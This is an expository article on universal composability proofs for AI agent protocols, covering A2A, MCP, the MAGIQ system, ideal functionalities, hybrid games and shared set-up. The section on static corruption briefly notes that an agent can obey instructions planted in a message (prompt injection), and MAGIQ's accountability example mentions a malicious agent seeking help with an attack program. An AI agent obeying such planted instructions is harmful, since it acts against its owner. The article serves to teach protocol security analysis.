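# Universal composability for AI agent protocols: ideal functionalities, hybrid games and static corruption

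## AI agents, their protocols and the cryptography they use

Universal composability (UC) is a cryptographic framework for proving that a protocol is as safe as an imagined trusted party doing the same job, whatever else runs alongside it. Ran Canetti published it in 2001, and cryptographers have since used it to analyse secure web connections, password login and network clocks. In 2026 it was applied to a newer kind of protocol, which governs how AI agents register, get permission to contact one another and exchange messages.

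An agent here is a program, driven by a language model, that acts and exchanges messages on behalf of its owner. The owner sets a goal and the agent picks the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, attribute much of the difficulty of controlling agents to this division of labour. In a conventional distributed system, programmers fix in code which component calls which. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with other material it has read, so the owner must grant authority before anyone knows exactly how the agent will use it.

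The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that links an AI agent to tools and databases. Agent2Agent (A2A), a newer open standard, lets agents from different makers find each other, delegate tasks and return results. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as vertical and A2A as horizontal. The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and more than 150 organisations back it. An A2A agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read before they send it work.

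A2A has no Provider, a central registry service that records agents and decides which may contact which. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0* that a client instead looks for an agent's card at a standard web address or searches a catalogue chosen by the builder.

### What a calendar agent needs from its protocol

Suppose Alice asks her calendar agent to arrange a meeting with Bob, who works at another company and has his own calendar agent. Alice's agent, the initiator, opens the session, and Bob's agent, the responder, answers. This exchange can fail in many ways, and the failures need different remedies.

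Bob's agent must first verify the identity of the program contacting it and that the program belongs to Alice. A2A partly addresses this. Since version 1.0, its specification has set out exactly how to sign an agent card and check the signature. This helps defend against shadowing, an attack in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. But a valid signature shows only that the card has not changed since someone signed it. Ghumare stresses that whether to trust the signer is a separate decision. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes another gap, found by engineers at the cloud data company Eon, which is that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person making the request. Bob's agent might know that a request came from Alice's company but not whether Alice or a colleague initiated it.

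Authorization determines what a known party may do. Bob may know who Alice is and still not want her agent to contact his. Zhou and Zhang observe that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, Alice's agent may be allowed to read her whole calendar but not to tell Bob's agent whom she is seeing on Wednesday. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP and A2A standardize endpoint authentication and coarse-grained scopes (broad labels such as "may read the calendar"), and finer permissions need other mechanisms.

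Message integrity means that a message such as "Tuesday at three" arrives unchanged. It also rules out replay, in which an attacker resends last week's acceptance as if it were new, and reordering, which can change the outcome of a negotiation even when the wording of every message stays the same.

Attribution is easy to confuse with integrity, and the difference matters only in a dispute. Suppose Bob's agent booked a paid consultation and Bob now denies it. Integrity was enough for Alice's agent to accept the message as genuine at the time, but Alice now needs attribution, meaning evidence that would convince a third party, such as an arbitrator who saw none of the exchange.

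An agent with a proven identity and every permission can still send ten thousand proposals, each of which makes Bob run his language model. A cap on messages, sessions or time would stop this, but somebody has to keep count within some defined scope, such as a session. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions from MCP in its July 2026 version. Every request now stands alone, and a server that needs continuity issues an explicit handle for the model to pass back. This makes large services easier to run, but it leaves any budget per session to the application. The version is still current, since the project has scheduled the next one for 30 March 2027.

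### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, for example, gives 256 bits. Depending on the use, it must be hard to find an input that produces a given output (pre-image resistance), a second input with the same output as a given one (second pre-image resistance), or any two different inputs with the same output (collision resistance).

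A digital signature scheme gives its user a secret key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Cryptographers define its security with a game called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA). A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker can then request signatures on any number of messages, choosing each one based on the earlier responses. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it never asked to have signed. Forging a signature on even a meaningless message counts as a win, so a scheme that is secure under this definition also prevents forgeries on meaningful ones.

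A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a single secret key that both ends share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. Bob's agent can use a MAC to verify that a message came from Alice's agent and was not altered (integrity), but a MAC alone can't prove to an arbitrator who sent it (attribution), because either agent could have produced the tag.

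A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, and returns a value that nobody without the key can tell from a random one. Protocols use such functions to derive many unpredictable values from one short secret.

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a public key belongs to a given name. Anyone who trusts the CA's public key can check the certificate. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, uses certificates to authenticate one or both ends of a connection, then sets up fresh keys to encrypt and authenticate the traffic. It protects the stream of bytes between two programs but does not track what those bytes mean to the programs, such as how many proposals Alice has made.

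### What a security proof promises

None of these tools is unbreakable, because an attacker can always guess a key or, with enough time, try them all. Security definitions therefore bound both the attacker's effort and its chance of success. Both bounds depend on a security parameter λ, which can be thought of as the length of the keys.

An efficient adversary may make random choices, and its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. An efficient adversary can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a polynomial multiplied by a negligible quantity is still negligible, so repeating an attack that has a negligible chance of success keeps the overall chance negligible. These definitions don't establish how safe a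 particular key length is, which has to be calculated with actual numbers.

Most proofs about whole protocols work by reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into a successful attack on one of its ingredients. Suppose a network has n honest agents that sign their messages, and an efficient attacker can, with probability ε, get Alice's agent to accept a message as signed by one of these n agents when that agent never signed it. Someone who wants to win the EUF-CMA game can use this attacker as follows.

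1. Receive a public key from the referee, and assign it to one of the n honest agents, picked at random.
2. Generate everybody else's keys and run the attacker inside this made-up network, asking the referee for a signature whenever the chosen agent has to sign.
3. When the attacker produces its forged message, submit it to the referee.

The attacker sees exactly what it would see in a real network, so it cannot tell which agent holds the planted key. Any forgery it produces is in that agent's name with probability 1/n, so the strategy wins the game with probability at least ε/n. If the signature scheme is secure, then ε/n is negligible, and so is ε. The strategy depends on knowing beforehand which agents will stay honest. If the attacker could take over the chosen agent partway through, the strategy would have to hand over a secret key that only the referee holds.

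Some proofs need more from a hash function than collision resistance, so cryptographers model it as a random oracle, an idealized public function that answers each new input with a fresh random string and repeats its earlier answer when an input recurs. Everyone, including the attacker, must query the oracle to compute a hash, so the prover can see the attacker's queries. No real hash function behaves like this. SHA-256, for example, is a short published program with nothing random in it. In 1998 Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any actual hash function in its place. Their schemes were contrived, and most practitioners still take a random-oracle proof as good evidence that an attack would have to exploit the inner workings of the hash function, though it is weaker evidence than a proof without the idealization.

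### MAGIQ and its trust assumptions

*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, May 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to bring this kind of proof to agents. It presents a system, designed by a team of five from the University of Calgary and Northeastern University, in which owners set rules for their agents' communication and cryptography enforces them. Two of the five had helped build its predecessor, SAGA, which also has a Provider. SAGA's designers had checked the basic security of its messages with the automated tool ProVerif, but they had no formal model of what it means to define and enforce a policy. MAGIQ's proof, in the UC framework, is meant to supply one.

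MAGIQ lets owners set which agents their agent may contact or answer, how many sessions it may take part in, how many task messages it may send in a session, and how long it may stay active. For example, Alice might allow her calendar agent two sessions with Bob's, ten messages in each, and five minutes of activity. The system applies such limits to an A-session, which is a policy-limited session between two agents, and to a C-session, in which one coordinating agent runs several A-sessions under a common budget. It counts messages with hash chains, in which each value is the hash of the one before. The security goals in Avizeh and colleagues match the calendar agent's needs fairly closely but are grouped differently. "Authorization soundness" covers both permission and limits on use, attribution is called accountability, and confidentiality is an additional goal.

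The other purpose is protection against quantum computers. On a large enough quantum computer, Shor's algorithm would break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, on which ordinary certificates and TLS have long relied. Grover's algorithm would only weaken hash functions and shared-key methods. A 2024 draft from the US standards institute NIST recommended deprecating the vulnerable public-key algorithms by 2030 and retiring them by 2035. MAGIQ therefore runs over a post-quantum form of TLS and signs with XMSS, a scheme whose security depends only on hash functions. A drawback of XMSS is that the signer must keep track of its stock of one-time keys, because no key may be used twice.

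The proof's guarantees depend on assumptions about the participants. The owners, whom the paper calls Users, and the certificate authority are trusted. The Provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning it follows the protocol but may draw conclusions from the data it handles, though an earlier passage in the paper simply calls it trusted. The team tried to minimize what the Provider learns but did not model that leakage, so the theorem does not show how much the Provider could infer about Alice's and Bob's dealings. Because the Provider is assumed to follow the protocol, the theorem also does not cover one that signs a permission Bob has refused.

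The assumption that users are trusted is somewhat at odds with the paper's motivation. In its main example of accountability, a malicious agent asks an innocent one for help with part of an attack program, and the innocent agent later needs evidence of who asked. That evidence is meant to lead to "the malicious user", who can be held legally responsible. But the assumptions as printed rule out malicious users, so the security proof covers only a malicious agent whose user is honest.

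Agents are the participants that the attacker can corrupt, and it can corrupt any number of them. It obtains each corrupted agent's secret keys and internal state, after which the agent may do anything. The attacker can also run copies of a corrupted agent on other machines and coordinate their actions. It controls the network, where it can read, delay, drop, replay or insert messages as far as the cryptography permits. It has a quantum computer, while the honest parties compute and communicate classically. Flooding the network to make a service unavailable is out of scope. The honest parties are assumed to have a synchronized clock, good randomness, trusted hardware protecting the software that signs for the user, and what the paper calls trusted direct access to a language model.

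The most important restriction on the attacker is that it must choose which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. This assumption is called static corruption, and Avizeh and colleagues describe it as a common simplification in UC proofs. It may be tolerable for stolen keys, but a language-model agent can also go wrong in the middle of a conversation by obeying instructions planted in a message (prompt injection), even if its keys are secure.

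## Real and ideal executions

The idea of comparing a protocol with an imagined trusted party goes back to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. Canetti's *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (2000) turned it into a definition meant to hold while other protocols run in the same system. The standard reference is now Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001), which went through major revisions in 2005, 2013 and 2018 before the Journal of the ACM published it in 2020.

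### Who talks to whom

In the real execution, the parties run the protocol π alongside two other programs, an adversary A and an environment E. A is the attacker inside the system. It controls any corrupted parties and carries all traffic between the parties, because Canetti models an unprotected network by giving every message to the attacker. E represents everything else, including the owners, other protocols and the attackers of those protocols. It chooses the parties' inputs, reads their outputs and can exchange messages with A at any moment, but it cannot directly see the parties' internal workings or the network. Only one machine runs at a time, and each passes control by sending a message, so A's choices about delivery largely determine the order of events. When the run ends, E outputs a single bit as its guess about whether the execution was real or ideal.

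In the ideal execution, E has the same interface, but the parties are "dummy parties" that pass their inputs to the ideal functionality F and pass back whatever F returns. F performs the whole task itself. The simulator S replaces the adversary and can communicate only with E and F. S learns only what F's program leaks about the honest parties and can influence the execution only in ways that F's program accepts.

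S must still show E everything a real attacker would show it. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) gives a simple example from encryption. A simulator that knows only the length of a secret message encrypts a string of zeros of that length and hands over the result. Anyone who could tell this ciphertext from the real one would have broken the encryption.

E must also learn which parties the attacker has corrupted. Otherwise, S could corrupt every party in the ideal execution to reproduce an attack that needed no corruption in the real one, and comparing the two executions would show very little about the protocol's security.

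### The definition and the order of its quantifiers

Write EXEC(π, A, E) for the bit that E outputs after a real execution and EXEC(F, S, E) for the bit it outputs after an ideal one. The protocol π UC-realizes F if

**for every A there is an S such that, for every E, EXEC(π, A, E) ≈ EXEC(F, S, E).**

A, S and E are all efficient programs. The sign ≈ means that the probability that E outputs 1 differs between the two executions by no more than a negligible amount in the security parameter λ, for every starting input to E of length polynomial in λ. An attacker can then do no more harm to the protocol than an attacker could do to F, and anyone can read F's short program to see how much that is.

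The one technical condition on E is that it must give the attacker at least as large a computing allowance as it gives all the parties together. Otherwise, an attacker might be unable to deliver even a fraction of the protocol's messages, and Canetti notes that some simple protocols would then fail to emulate themselves.

The simulator S is chosen after the adversary A, so the prover may tailor it to the attack. Because S is chosen before the environment E, the same simulator has to work in every environment, including ones nobody had thought of when the protocol was designed. The composition theorem, which lets a protocol proved secure replace its ideal functionality inside a larger system, relies on S working in every environment.

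Canetti proves that allowing a different simulator for each environment gives an equivalent definition, although the requirement looks much weaker. The proof uses a universal environment, which takes as input the code of any other environment, an input for that code and a time limit, and runs the code on that input within the limit. A simulator that works against the universal environment works against every environment. The argument fails if environments start without any meaningful input. It also failed in earlier versions of the framework, where a fixed polynomial limited each machine's running time, so no single environment could run all the others.

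### The dummy adversary, and why the simulator cannot rewind

A prover needs to consider only the dummy adversary D, rather than every possible A. D delivers messages according to E's instructions and forwards to E whatever it receives. *GNUC* (Hofheinz and Shoup, 2011), an alternative to Canetti's framework, describes D as essentially a wire between the environment and the protocol.

A simulator for the dummy adversary D is enough because the environment E can run any other attacker itself. Suppose the simulator S_D works for D. To build a simulator for another attacker A, we run A and S_D side by side. A produces its attack, and S_D translates it for the ideal execution. If some environment E could detect this combination, then a larger environment containing both E and A could detect S_D, contradicting the assumption that S_D works for D. Canetti's earlier proofs of this result contained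 an error because they did not ensure that the dummy adversary ran in polynomial time.

The definition is also hard to satisfy because E takes part throughout. Many older proofs rely on rewinding, in which the simulator runs the attacker, sees how it responds, returns it to an earlier state and tries again with a better message. When D is the attacker, the responses come from E, which S does not control, so S cannot return E to an earlier state.

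A simulator needs some power that the real participants lack, or a real cheat could just run the simulator's program. Rewinding used to supply that power. Commitment protocols, the digital version of putting a choice in a sealed envelope and opening it later, show what happens without it. The simulator has to work out what a corrupted sender has committed to so that it can tell F, but if it could do so with no special advantage, an ordinary receiver could also learn the choice early. Canetti and Fischlin showed in *Universally Composable Commitments* that no two-party protocol achieves UC commitment without some trusted set-up. With set-up, the simulator can get its advantage by choosing the set-up values itself. As Lindell explains, a public reference string from a trusted source is enough to compute any functionality securely, however many parties are corrupt.

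### A refund order, step by step

Suppose Alice runs an online shop with two agents, a support agent that deals with complaints and a payments agent that sends money. Carol returns a lamp, and the support agent orders a refund of 120 dollars. The attacker controls the network between the two agents but corrupts neither. The payments agent has obtained the support agent's public key from a directory it trusts.

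In a first attempt at a protocol, the support agent signs the order "refund Carol 120 dollars" and sends it with the signature to the payments agent, which checks the signature and pays.

Alice wants each order to take effect at most once. The functionality F_refund, which starts with a counter n at zero, expresses this.

1. When the support agent submits an order m, add one to n, store (n, m) as waiting, and send (n, m) to the attacker.
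2. When the attacker sends "deliver i" and order i is waiting, mark it as delivered and output it to the payments agent. Otherwise do nothing.

The first step leaks the order, because Alice has not asked for secrecy. The second lets the attacker delay orders, drop them or change their sequence, but not alter, invent or repeat them.

The following environment, working through the dummy adversary, exposes the flaw in the protocol.

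1. Give the support agent one order to refund Carol 120 dollars.
2. Take the signed message that D reports from the network.
3. Tell D to deliver it to the payments agent, and then to deliver it again.
4. Output 1 if the payments agent pays twice, and 0 otherwise.

In the real execution, Carol gets 240 dollars and E always outputs 1. In the ideal execution, F_refund has stored one order and no message from a simulator can make it issue a second payment, so E always outputs 0. The probabilities that E outputs 1 in the two executions differ by 1, the maximum, which is not negligible. This happens without any forgery, and the signature scheme remains secure.

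To repair the protocol, the support agent numbers its orders and signs the session identifier, both agents' names, the number and the order together. The payments agent pays only if the signature, session and names are right and it has not already paid an order with that number. It then adds the number to its list of paid orders.

The counter alone defeats the environment above. The session identifier is needed because agents keep their keys from one session to the next. Without it, if the February session starts again from order 1 with an empty list, January's order 1 would be accepted again for another 120 dollars. Canetti, Shahaf and Vald's *Universally Composable Authentication and Key-Exchange with Global PKI* analyses a common protocol that gives every message its own session identifier, which makes a counter unnecessary. Avizeh and colleagues combine the two methods in MAGIQ, where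 each link of a hash chain includes its position, the session identifier and the other agent's name.

To prove the repaired protocol secure, we need a simulator for the dummy adversary. It works as follows.

1. Generate a signing key pair and present the public key to E as the support agent's.
2. When F_refund reports (n, m), sign the session identifier, names, n and m, and show E the result as if it had come from the network.
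3. When E asks to deliver a message numbered i to the payments agent, make the same checks that the payments agent would make, using a list of the numbers already delivered. If the message fails, ignore it.
4. If it passes and matches order i as F_refund reported it, send "deliver i" to F_refund and add i to the list.
5. If it passes but F_refund never reported such an order, stop and declare a forgery.

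Unless the simulator reaches step 5, E cannot tell the executions apart at all. The signatures come from the same algorithm, and the payments agent pays in exactly the same cases. Therefore

|Pr[E outputs 1 in the real execution] − Pr[E outputs 1 in the ideal execution]| ≤ Pr[forgery].

The last step is to show that a forgery is unlikely, using a reduction like the one described earlier. The referee of the unforgeability game (EUF-CMA) supplies the public key and the signatures, and any message that brings the simulator to step 5 wins the game. If the signature scheme is secure, the probability of a forgery is negligible, and the repaired protocol UC-realizes F_refund. Larger protocols need a series of such comparisons.

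The simulator has the special power to choose the key here because the directory serves only this session. A public directory that other protocols also consult needs a different treatment. The protocol still needs some set-up, because Canetti proves that without any, the only protocols that realize authenticated message delivery are ones that practically never output anything. The security proof for this protocol also assumes that the payments agent keeps its list, and an agent restored from yesterday's backup might well pay Carol again.

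### Games and stand-alone simulation

EUF-CMA is a game-based definition. It specifies what the attacker may do and what counts as a win, and the signatures in the first refund protocol satisfy it. An analyst who had thought of replay could write another game to cover it, and then one for orders sent to the wrong agent, but could still miss other attacks. A functionality instead describes the behaviour that is allowed, so a proof excludes everything else. Hofheinz and Shoup say that such a proof usually makes clear what a protocol achieves and against which attacks.

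However, UC is no stronger for signatures. Canetti proves in the lecture slides *Selected Topics in Cryptography* that a signature scheme realizes the ideal signature functionality if and only if it satisfies EUF-CMA.

Stand-alone simulation also compares a real execution with an ideal one, but in its basic form, with corruptions fixed in advance, the environment only supplies the inputs before the run and collects the outputs afterwards. It can't use a message it has just seen to choose the next input, or carry the message into another protocol. A stand-alone proof therefore covers protocols that run one after another. Canetti points out that some natural protocols that meet the stand-alone definition fail when just two copies run at once.

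Hofheinz and Shoup use textbook RSA encryption with exponent 3 to illustrate the broader danger of combining copies. A message m is encrypted as m³ mod N, where N is the recipient's public modulus. A single ciphertext may hide m reasonably well, but if three people encrypt the same m under different moduli, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts using the Chinese remainder theorem to recover m³ as an ordinary whole number, and then take its cube root.

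### Running a real trusted party

An ideal functionality such as F_refund is part of a definition, and nobody runs it. Alice's shop contains only two agents, some keys and a list of numbers. Some researchers, however, propose building a trusted party and using a language model to do its work.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a model and a prompt, and on rules that each input is a 32-bit integer and the output is either "first" or "second". The model must run in an environment that controls its inputs and outputs, and it must not retain anything it processes. Cryptography already solves this problem, so the approach is attractive instead for tasks too loosely defined for a cryptographic protocol,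 such as comparing two confidential documents by their meaning.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built the first working version. They run the model inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and can sign a statement of what code it is running. The party checking the statement sends a fresh random value for the hardware to include, so nobody can replay an old statement. Since a model can reveal secrets in its answers even on perfect hardware, they also train it to resist repeating them and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. They cite overheads of hundreds of seconds per token for running such models under cryptography instead.

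In UC terms, a system like this belongs in the real execution, because it can fail and someone would have to prove that it realizes a functionality. F_refund cannot pay twice because its program prevents it, whereas a model asked to compare two fortunes may get the answer wrong. Duddu and He's system also depends on the hardware's manufacturer, and their threat model leaves out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. Shumailov and colleagues call their guarantees heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones. They consider some of this weakness inherent, because a request in ordinary language may not correspond to any exact function, in which case nobody can write down the F that a proof would need. Their rule against memory would also be awkward for Alice, since a model with no memory can't recognize a second copy of an order unless somebody else keeps the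 list and supplies it each time.

### Wrong specifications and missing messages

A UC proof shows that a protocol matches its functionality, but the functionality itself may be wrong. If the step "mark it as delivered" were removed from F_refund, orders would stay waiting forever, and the original protocol, which paid Carol twice, would become provably secure. F_refund also does not check that Carol returned the lamp, so if she persuades the support agent to grant an undeserved refund, the protocol will deliver that order faithfully and exactly once.

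Experts make mistakes in specifications too. *Universally Composable Signatures, Certification and Authentication* (Canetti, 2003) corrected flaws in the signature functionality from the original 2001 paper and in later attempts by others. Canetti's lecture slides go through several failed drafts, including one that let a corrupt signer disown a signature by having it pass one check and fail the next. Early versions of the functionality for authenticated messages had the opposite fault of guaranteeing too much. They prevented an attacker who took over the sender before delivery from changing the message, but reasonable protocols do not prevent this.

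UC alone also does not guarantee that messages arrive. F_refund delivers an order only when the attacker allows it, which may never happen. A protocol in which both agents ignore all inputs and never send a message UC-realizes F_refund perfectly, with a simulator that also does nothing. This protocol prevents Carol from being paid twice, but only by never paying her. If Alice wants refunds to go through within a day, she has to put that deadline in the functionality, give it a clock, and assume a network that delivers on time.

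## The composition theorem and shared set-up

The security proof for the repaired refund protocol covers a single session between Alice's support agent and her payments agent. Her shop will run hundreds of sessions, some at the same time, alongside software unrelated to refunds. Canetti's composition theorem extends a proof about one session to all of them, provided the sessions share nothing. Real agents share things such as keys, clocks and hash functions, and cryptographers took nearly two decades to extend the theorem properly to cover this sharing.

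### Protocols that call ideal functionalities

In the hybrid model, the parties of a protocol exchange messages as usual but can also call ideal functionalities as subroutines. For example, Alice's refund desk could be a protocol ρ that opens a new instance of F_refund every month, passes it the refunds she has approved, and checks the payments against the approvals at the end. A protocol like ρ may call any number of instances at once, and each instance has its own session identifier and runs independently.

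The shop needs a real protocol π in place of F_refund. Write ρ[F→π] for the protocol that follows ρ but starts a session of π wherever ρ would call an instance of F. The theorem is:

**If π UC-realizes F, then ρ[F→π] UC-emulates ρ.**

A protocol UC-emulates ρ if it meets the usual definition of UC-realization with ρ in place of the ideal functionality. So if ρ UC-realizes a larger functionality G, such as one that never pays out more in a month than Alice approved, then ρ[F→π] also UC-realizes G.

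An attacker might use what it learns in the March session against the April session or the refund desk. Under the theorem, any such coordinated attack amounts to an attack on ρ plus separate attacks on single instances of F. The theorem lets Alice design her shop in modules, and it also covers attacks that involve the rest of the network, including programs nobody has written yet, because ρ can stand for those too.

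The composition theorem requires all the programs to run in polynomial time, and ρ must not use the same session identifier for a call to F and a call to π. Only the main machines of a π session may exchange inputs and outputs with the outside, a property called subroutine respecting. Each session must also keep a directory of its machines and let the attacker read it.

Hofheinz and Shoup showed why the theorem needs something like the directory. In their example, one program receives a bit from the attacker and outputs it, and another outputs the opposite bit. Each emulates the other, because a simulator can flip the bit before passing it on. Suppose an outer program chooses between them according to a bit c that the attacker never sees, and the copying program is then replaced with the flipping one. The simulator has to flip the attacker's bit if c is 0 and leave it alone if c is 1, but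 it cannot learn c. The theorem as published in 2005 was therefore, strictly speaking, false, although Hofheinz and Shoup stress that their objections exposed no gap in the security proofs of existing protocols. With a directory, the simulator can look up which program is running.

### Replacing sessions one at a time

Suppose ρ opens m sessions, and every environment has advantage at most ε in distinguishing a single session of π from F with its simulator S_π. The simulator for the whole system runs a separate copy of S_π for each session and relays all other messages unchanged.

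To bound its error, define a series of intermediate experiments, or hybrid games, H_0 to H_m. In H_i, the first i sessions run the real protocol π, and the remaining m − i use F with a copy of S_π. H_0 is then the execution of ρ with ideal functionalities, and H_m is the execution of ρ[F→π]. If p_i is the probability that the environment E outputs 1 in H_i, then

|p_m − p_0| ≤ |p_1 − p_0| + |p_2 − p_1| + … + |p_m − p_(m−1)| ≤ m·ε.

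Each term is at most ε because H_(i−1) and H_i differ only in session i. To show this, we define an environment E_i that internally runs E, the parties of ρ and every session except session i. If session i runs π, E_i reproduces H_i, and if it runs F with S_π, E_i reproduces H_(i−1). If E could distinguish H_(i−1) from H_i with advantage greater than ε, E_i could therefore distinguish π from F with S_π equally well, which contradicts the assumption about π. S_π must work in every environment because the E_i are all different and contain attackers on other sessions.

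In Canetti's full model, the parties of ρ cannot know which session is the i-th to start anywhere in the system, so the experiment, rather than the protocol, does the switching.

For a million sessions (about 2^20) and an ε of 2^(−80), the bound is about 2^(−60). A designer has to choose an ε that holds for environments as large as E_i, which also run all the other sessions. More sessions therefore increase both the factor m and the computing power that π has to withstand. Asymptotically, m·ε stays negligible because m is at most polynomial.

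### One key for many sessions

In the proof for the refund protocol, the simulator generated the support agent's key pair. If Alice's shop runs twelve monthly sessions, twelve copies of that simulator will generate twelve different public keys, while the real support agent has only one. The environment can therefore distinguish the simulation from the real execution by comparing the public keys across sessions.

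Canetti and Rabin dealt with this problem in *Universal Composition with Joint State* (2003). They define a multi-session functionality that behaves like many independent copies of F, one for each session identifier. The designer proves once that a single protocol with a single key realizes this functionality, and can then replace all the copies of F with that protocol. For signatures, signing the session identifier along with each message is enough, as the repaired refund protocol already does.

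MAGIQ does much the same thing less directly. The owner signs only the last value of a hash chain and the chain's length, but the session identifier is already hashed into that value, which the other agent recomputes. A signature copied into another session fails this check unless the attacker can find a collision. However, Avizeh and colleagues do not use a joint-state theorem in their proof. MAGIQ's sessions also share a stock of one-time XMSS keys. If two simultaneous sessions used the same key, an attacker might be able to forge signatures, and a proof about one session in isolation would not reveal this.

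Joint state works when the designer knows which protocols will share the key. A clock or a hash function is open to everyone.

### Clocks and hash functions that everyone uses

In the ordinary hybrid model, a clock functionality belongs to the protocol that calls it. The ideal execution contains no such clock, so the simulator simulates one and can report any time. If the payments agent's clock also serves Alice's tax software, the environment can read the time through that software and detect a mismatch with the simulator's report.

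In *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup*, Canetti, Dodis and colleagues (2007) therefore let the environment reach shared set-up directly, through other protocols of its choice. One of their concerns was deniability. When keys are public and long-lived, a recording of a real conversation may well convince an outsider. A proof that lets the simulator invent the keys can hide this, because the simulator can then invent a whole conversation too, which makes recordings seem worthless as evidence.

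Their framework was more complicated than UC and required an analyst to consider a protocol alongside others from the start. Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Composition with Global Subroutines*, brought global set-up back into plain UC. They wrap one session of π and the shared subroutine γ, such as a clock, in a "transparent envelope". The envelope doesn't change how the two behave, but the whole package is subroutine respecting, so the original theorem applies. If π with γ emulates φ with γ, then ρ[φ→π] emulates ρ, even when ρ and all the sessions use the same γ. Badertscher and colleagues also found inaccuracies in the older framework and had to repair an argument that used it to replace an ideal cryptocurrency ledger with Bitcoin's protocol while both relied on a global clock.

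This result covers replacing φ while γ stays ideal, but not replacing γ itself, for example with a protocol that synchronizes computers over the internet. Badertscher, Hesse and Zikas (2020) showed in *On the (Ir)Replaceability of Global Setups* that security statements do not automatically hold after γ is replaced, because the simulator may have used some influence over the ideal set-up that it would not have over the real one.

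Hash functions raise the same difficulty. Many protocols use SHA-256, but a traditional random-oracle proof treats the oracle as private to the protocol under study. Canetti, Jain and Scafuro (2014), in *Practical UC security with a Global Random Oracle*, point out that such a proof gives no guarantee once arbitrary other protocols use the same hash function. They use a single oracle that all protocols can query.

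### Why two strangers cannot commit

Protocols would be easier to model without set-up. Suppose Alice's purchasing agent and Bob's sales agent want to exchange sealed prices. Each commits to a price, and then they open their commitments together. Without a composable guarantee, Bob's agent might copy the commitment from Alice's agent, send it back as its own and then copy the opening, so the two prices would always match.

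The ideal functionality F_com stores a value from the committer, tells the receiver only that a commitment exists, and reveals the value when the committer opens it. Canetti and Fischlin proved that no two-party protocol realizes F_com without set-up. Their proof turns the simulator into an attack, and for a one-bit value it goes as follows.

1. Assume that π realizes F_com without set-up and finishes when both parties are honest.
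2. Let the environment control the committer. It picks a random bit b, follows the honest committer's program, waits until the receiver reports a commitment, and then opens it.
3. In the ideal execution, F_com reports a commitment only after the simulator has submitted a bit, and later reveals that same bit. The simulator must therefore find b from the commitment messages alone, before the opening. It cannot rewind the environment and has no set-up to manipulate.
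4. Now take an honest committer and a corrupted receiver. The receiver runs the simulator's program, feeds it the committer's messages, and reads off the bit that it submits.
5. In the real execution, this receiver learns b before the opening almost every time. In the ideal execution, F_com has revealed nothing about b, so no simulator can guess it with probability better than 1/2. An environment that checks the early guess can tell the executions apart, so π does not realize F_com after all.

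A reference string from a trusted source breaks the argument at step 4, because the simulator can create the string together with a secret that opens commitments, and a real receiver does not have that secret. But if everyone shares the string and the simulator can't choose it, the receiver can run the simulator with the same string, and the attack works again. Canetti, Dodis and colleagues proved that commitment is impossible in that setting too.

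Canetti, Jain and Scafuro build commitments with a global random oracle as the only trusted set-up. Their construction works because the simulator can see certain hash queries made by the attacker, which an ordinary receiver cannot see. It requires some extra communication. *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) proves that one message to commit and one to open are not enough with this kind of oracle.

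Two A2A agents that meet without a common registry still share some set-up, because both can compute SHA-256. If we accept the idealized hash function, they can exchange sealed prices securely. Alice's agent still can't verify that it is dealing with Bob's, because authenticated delivery needs its own set-up. The owners must trust a common certificate authority, exchange keys beforehand or find some other source of trusted keys. Despite the impossibility result, simpler commitments can still be secure when used alone, but each combination with other protocols needs its own analysis.

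### How MAGIQ is assembled

MAGIQ does have common authorities, and its proof takes place in a hybrid model with four components.

| Component | What it does in the model | What replaces it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Secure channel | Carries messages between two parties and leaks only metadata such as their length | Post-quantum TLS |
| Certificate authority | Stores the first value a party registers and shows it on request, with no changes or revocation | A trusted certificate authority |
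| Global clock | Holds a whole number that anyone can read and only the environment can advance | A network clock |
| Global random oracle | Gives a random answer to each new query, some of which the simulator may set | SHA-256 and functions built from it |

The main theorem of Avizeh and colleagues is that MAGIQ UC-realizes functionalities for registration, authorization, A-sessions and C-sessions in this model. Applying the theorem to running software requires justifying each replacement in the right-hand column.

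The channel requires a proof that post-quantum TLS realizes the functionality against an attacker with a quantum computer. Avizeh and colleagues take the functionality from a 2008 analysis of ordinary TLS and assume that it also describes the post-quantum version. The proof treats the certificate authority as part of MAGIQ, so the simulator plays the authority and generates everyone's keys. It could not do this if other protocols also used the authority's certificates. The proof treats only the clock and the random oracle as global, and the clock is subject to the replacement problem that Badertscher, Hesse and Zikas identified.

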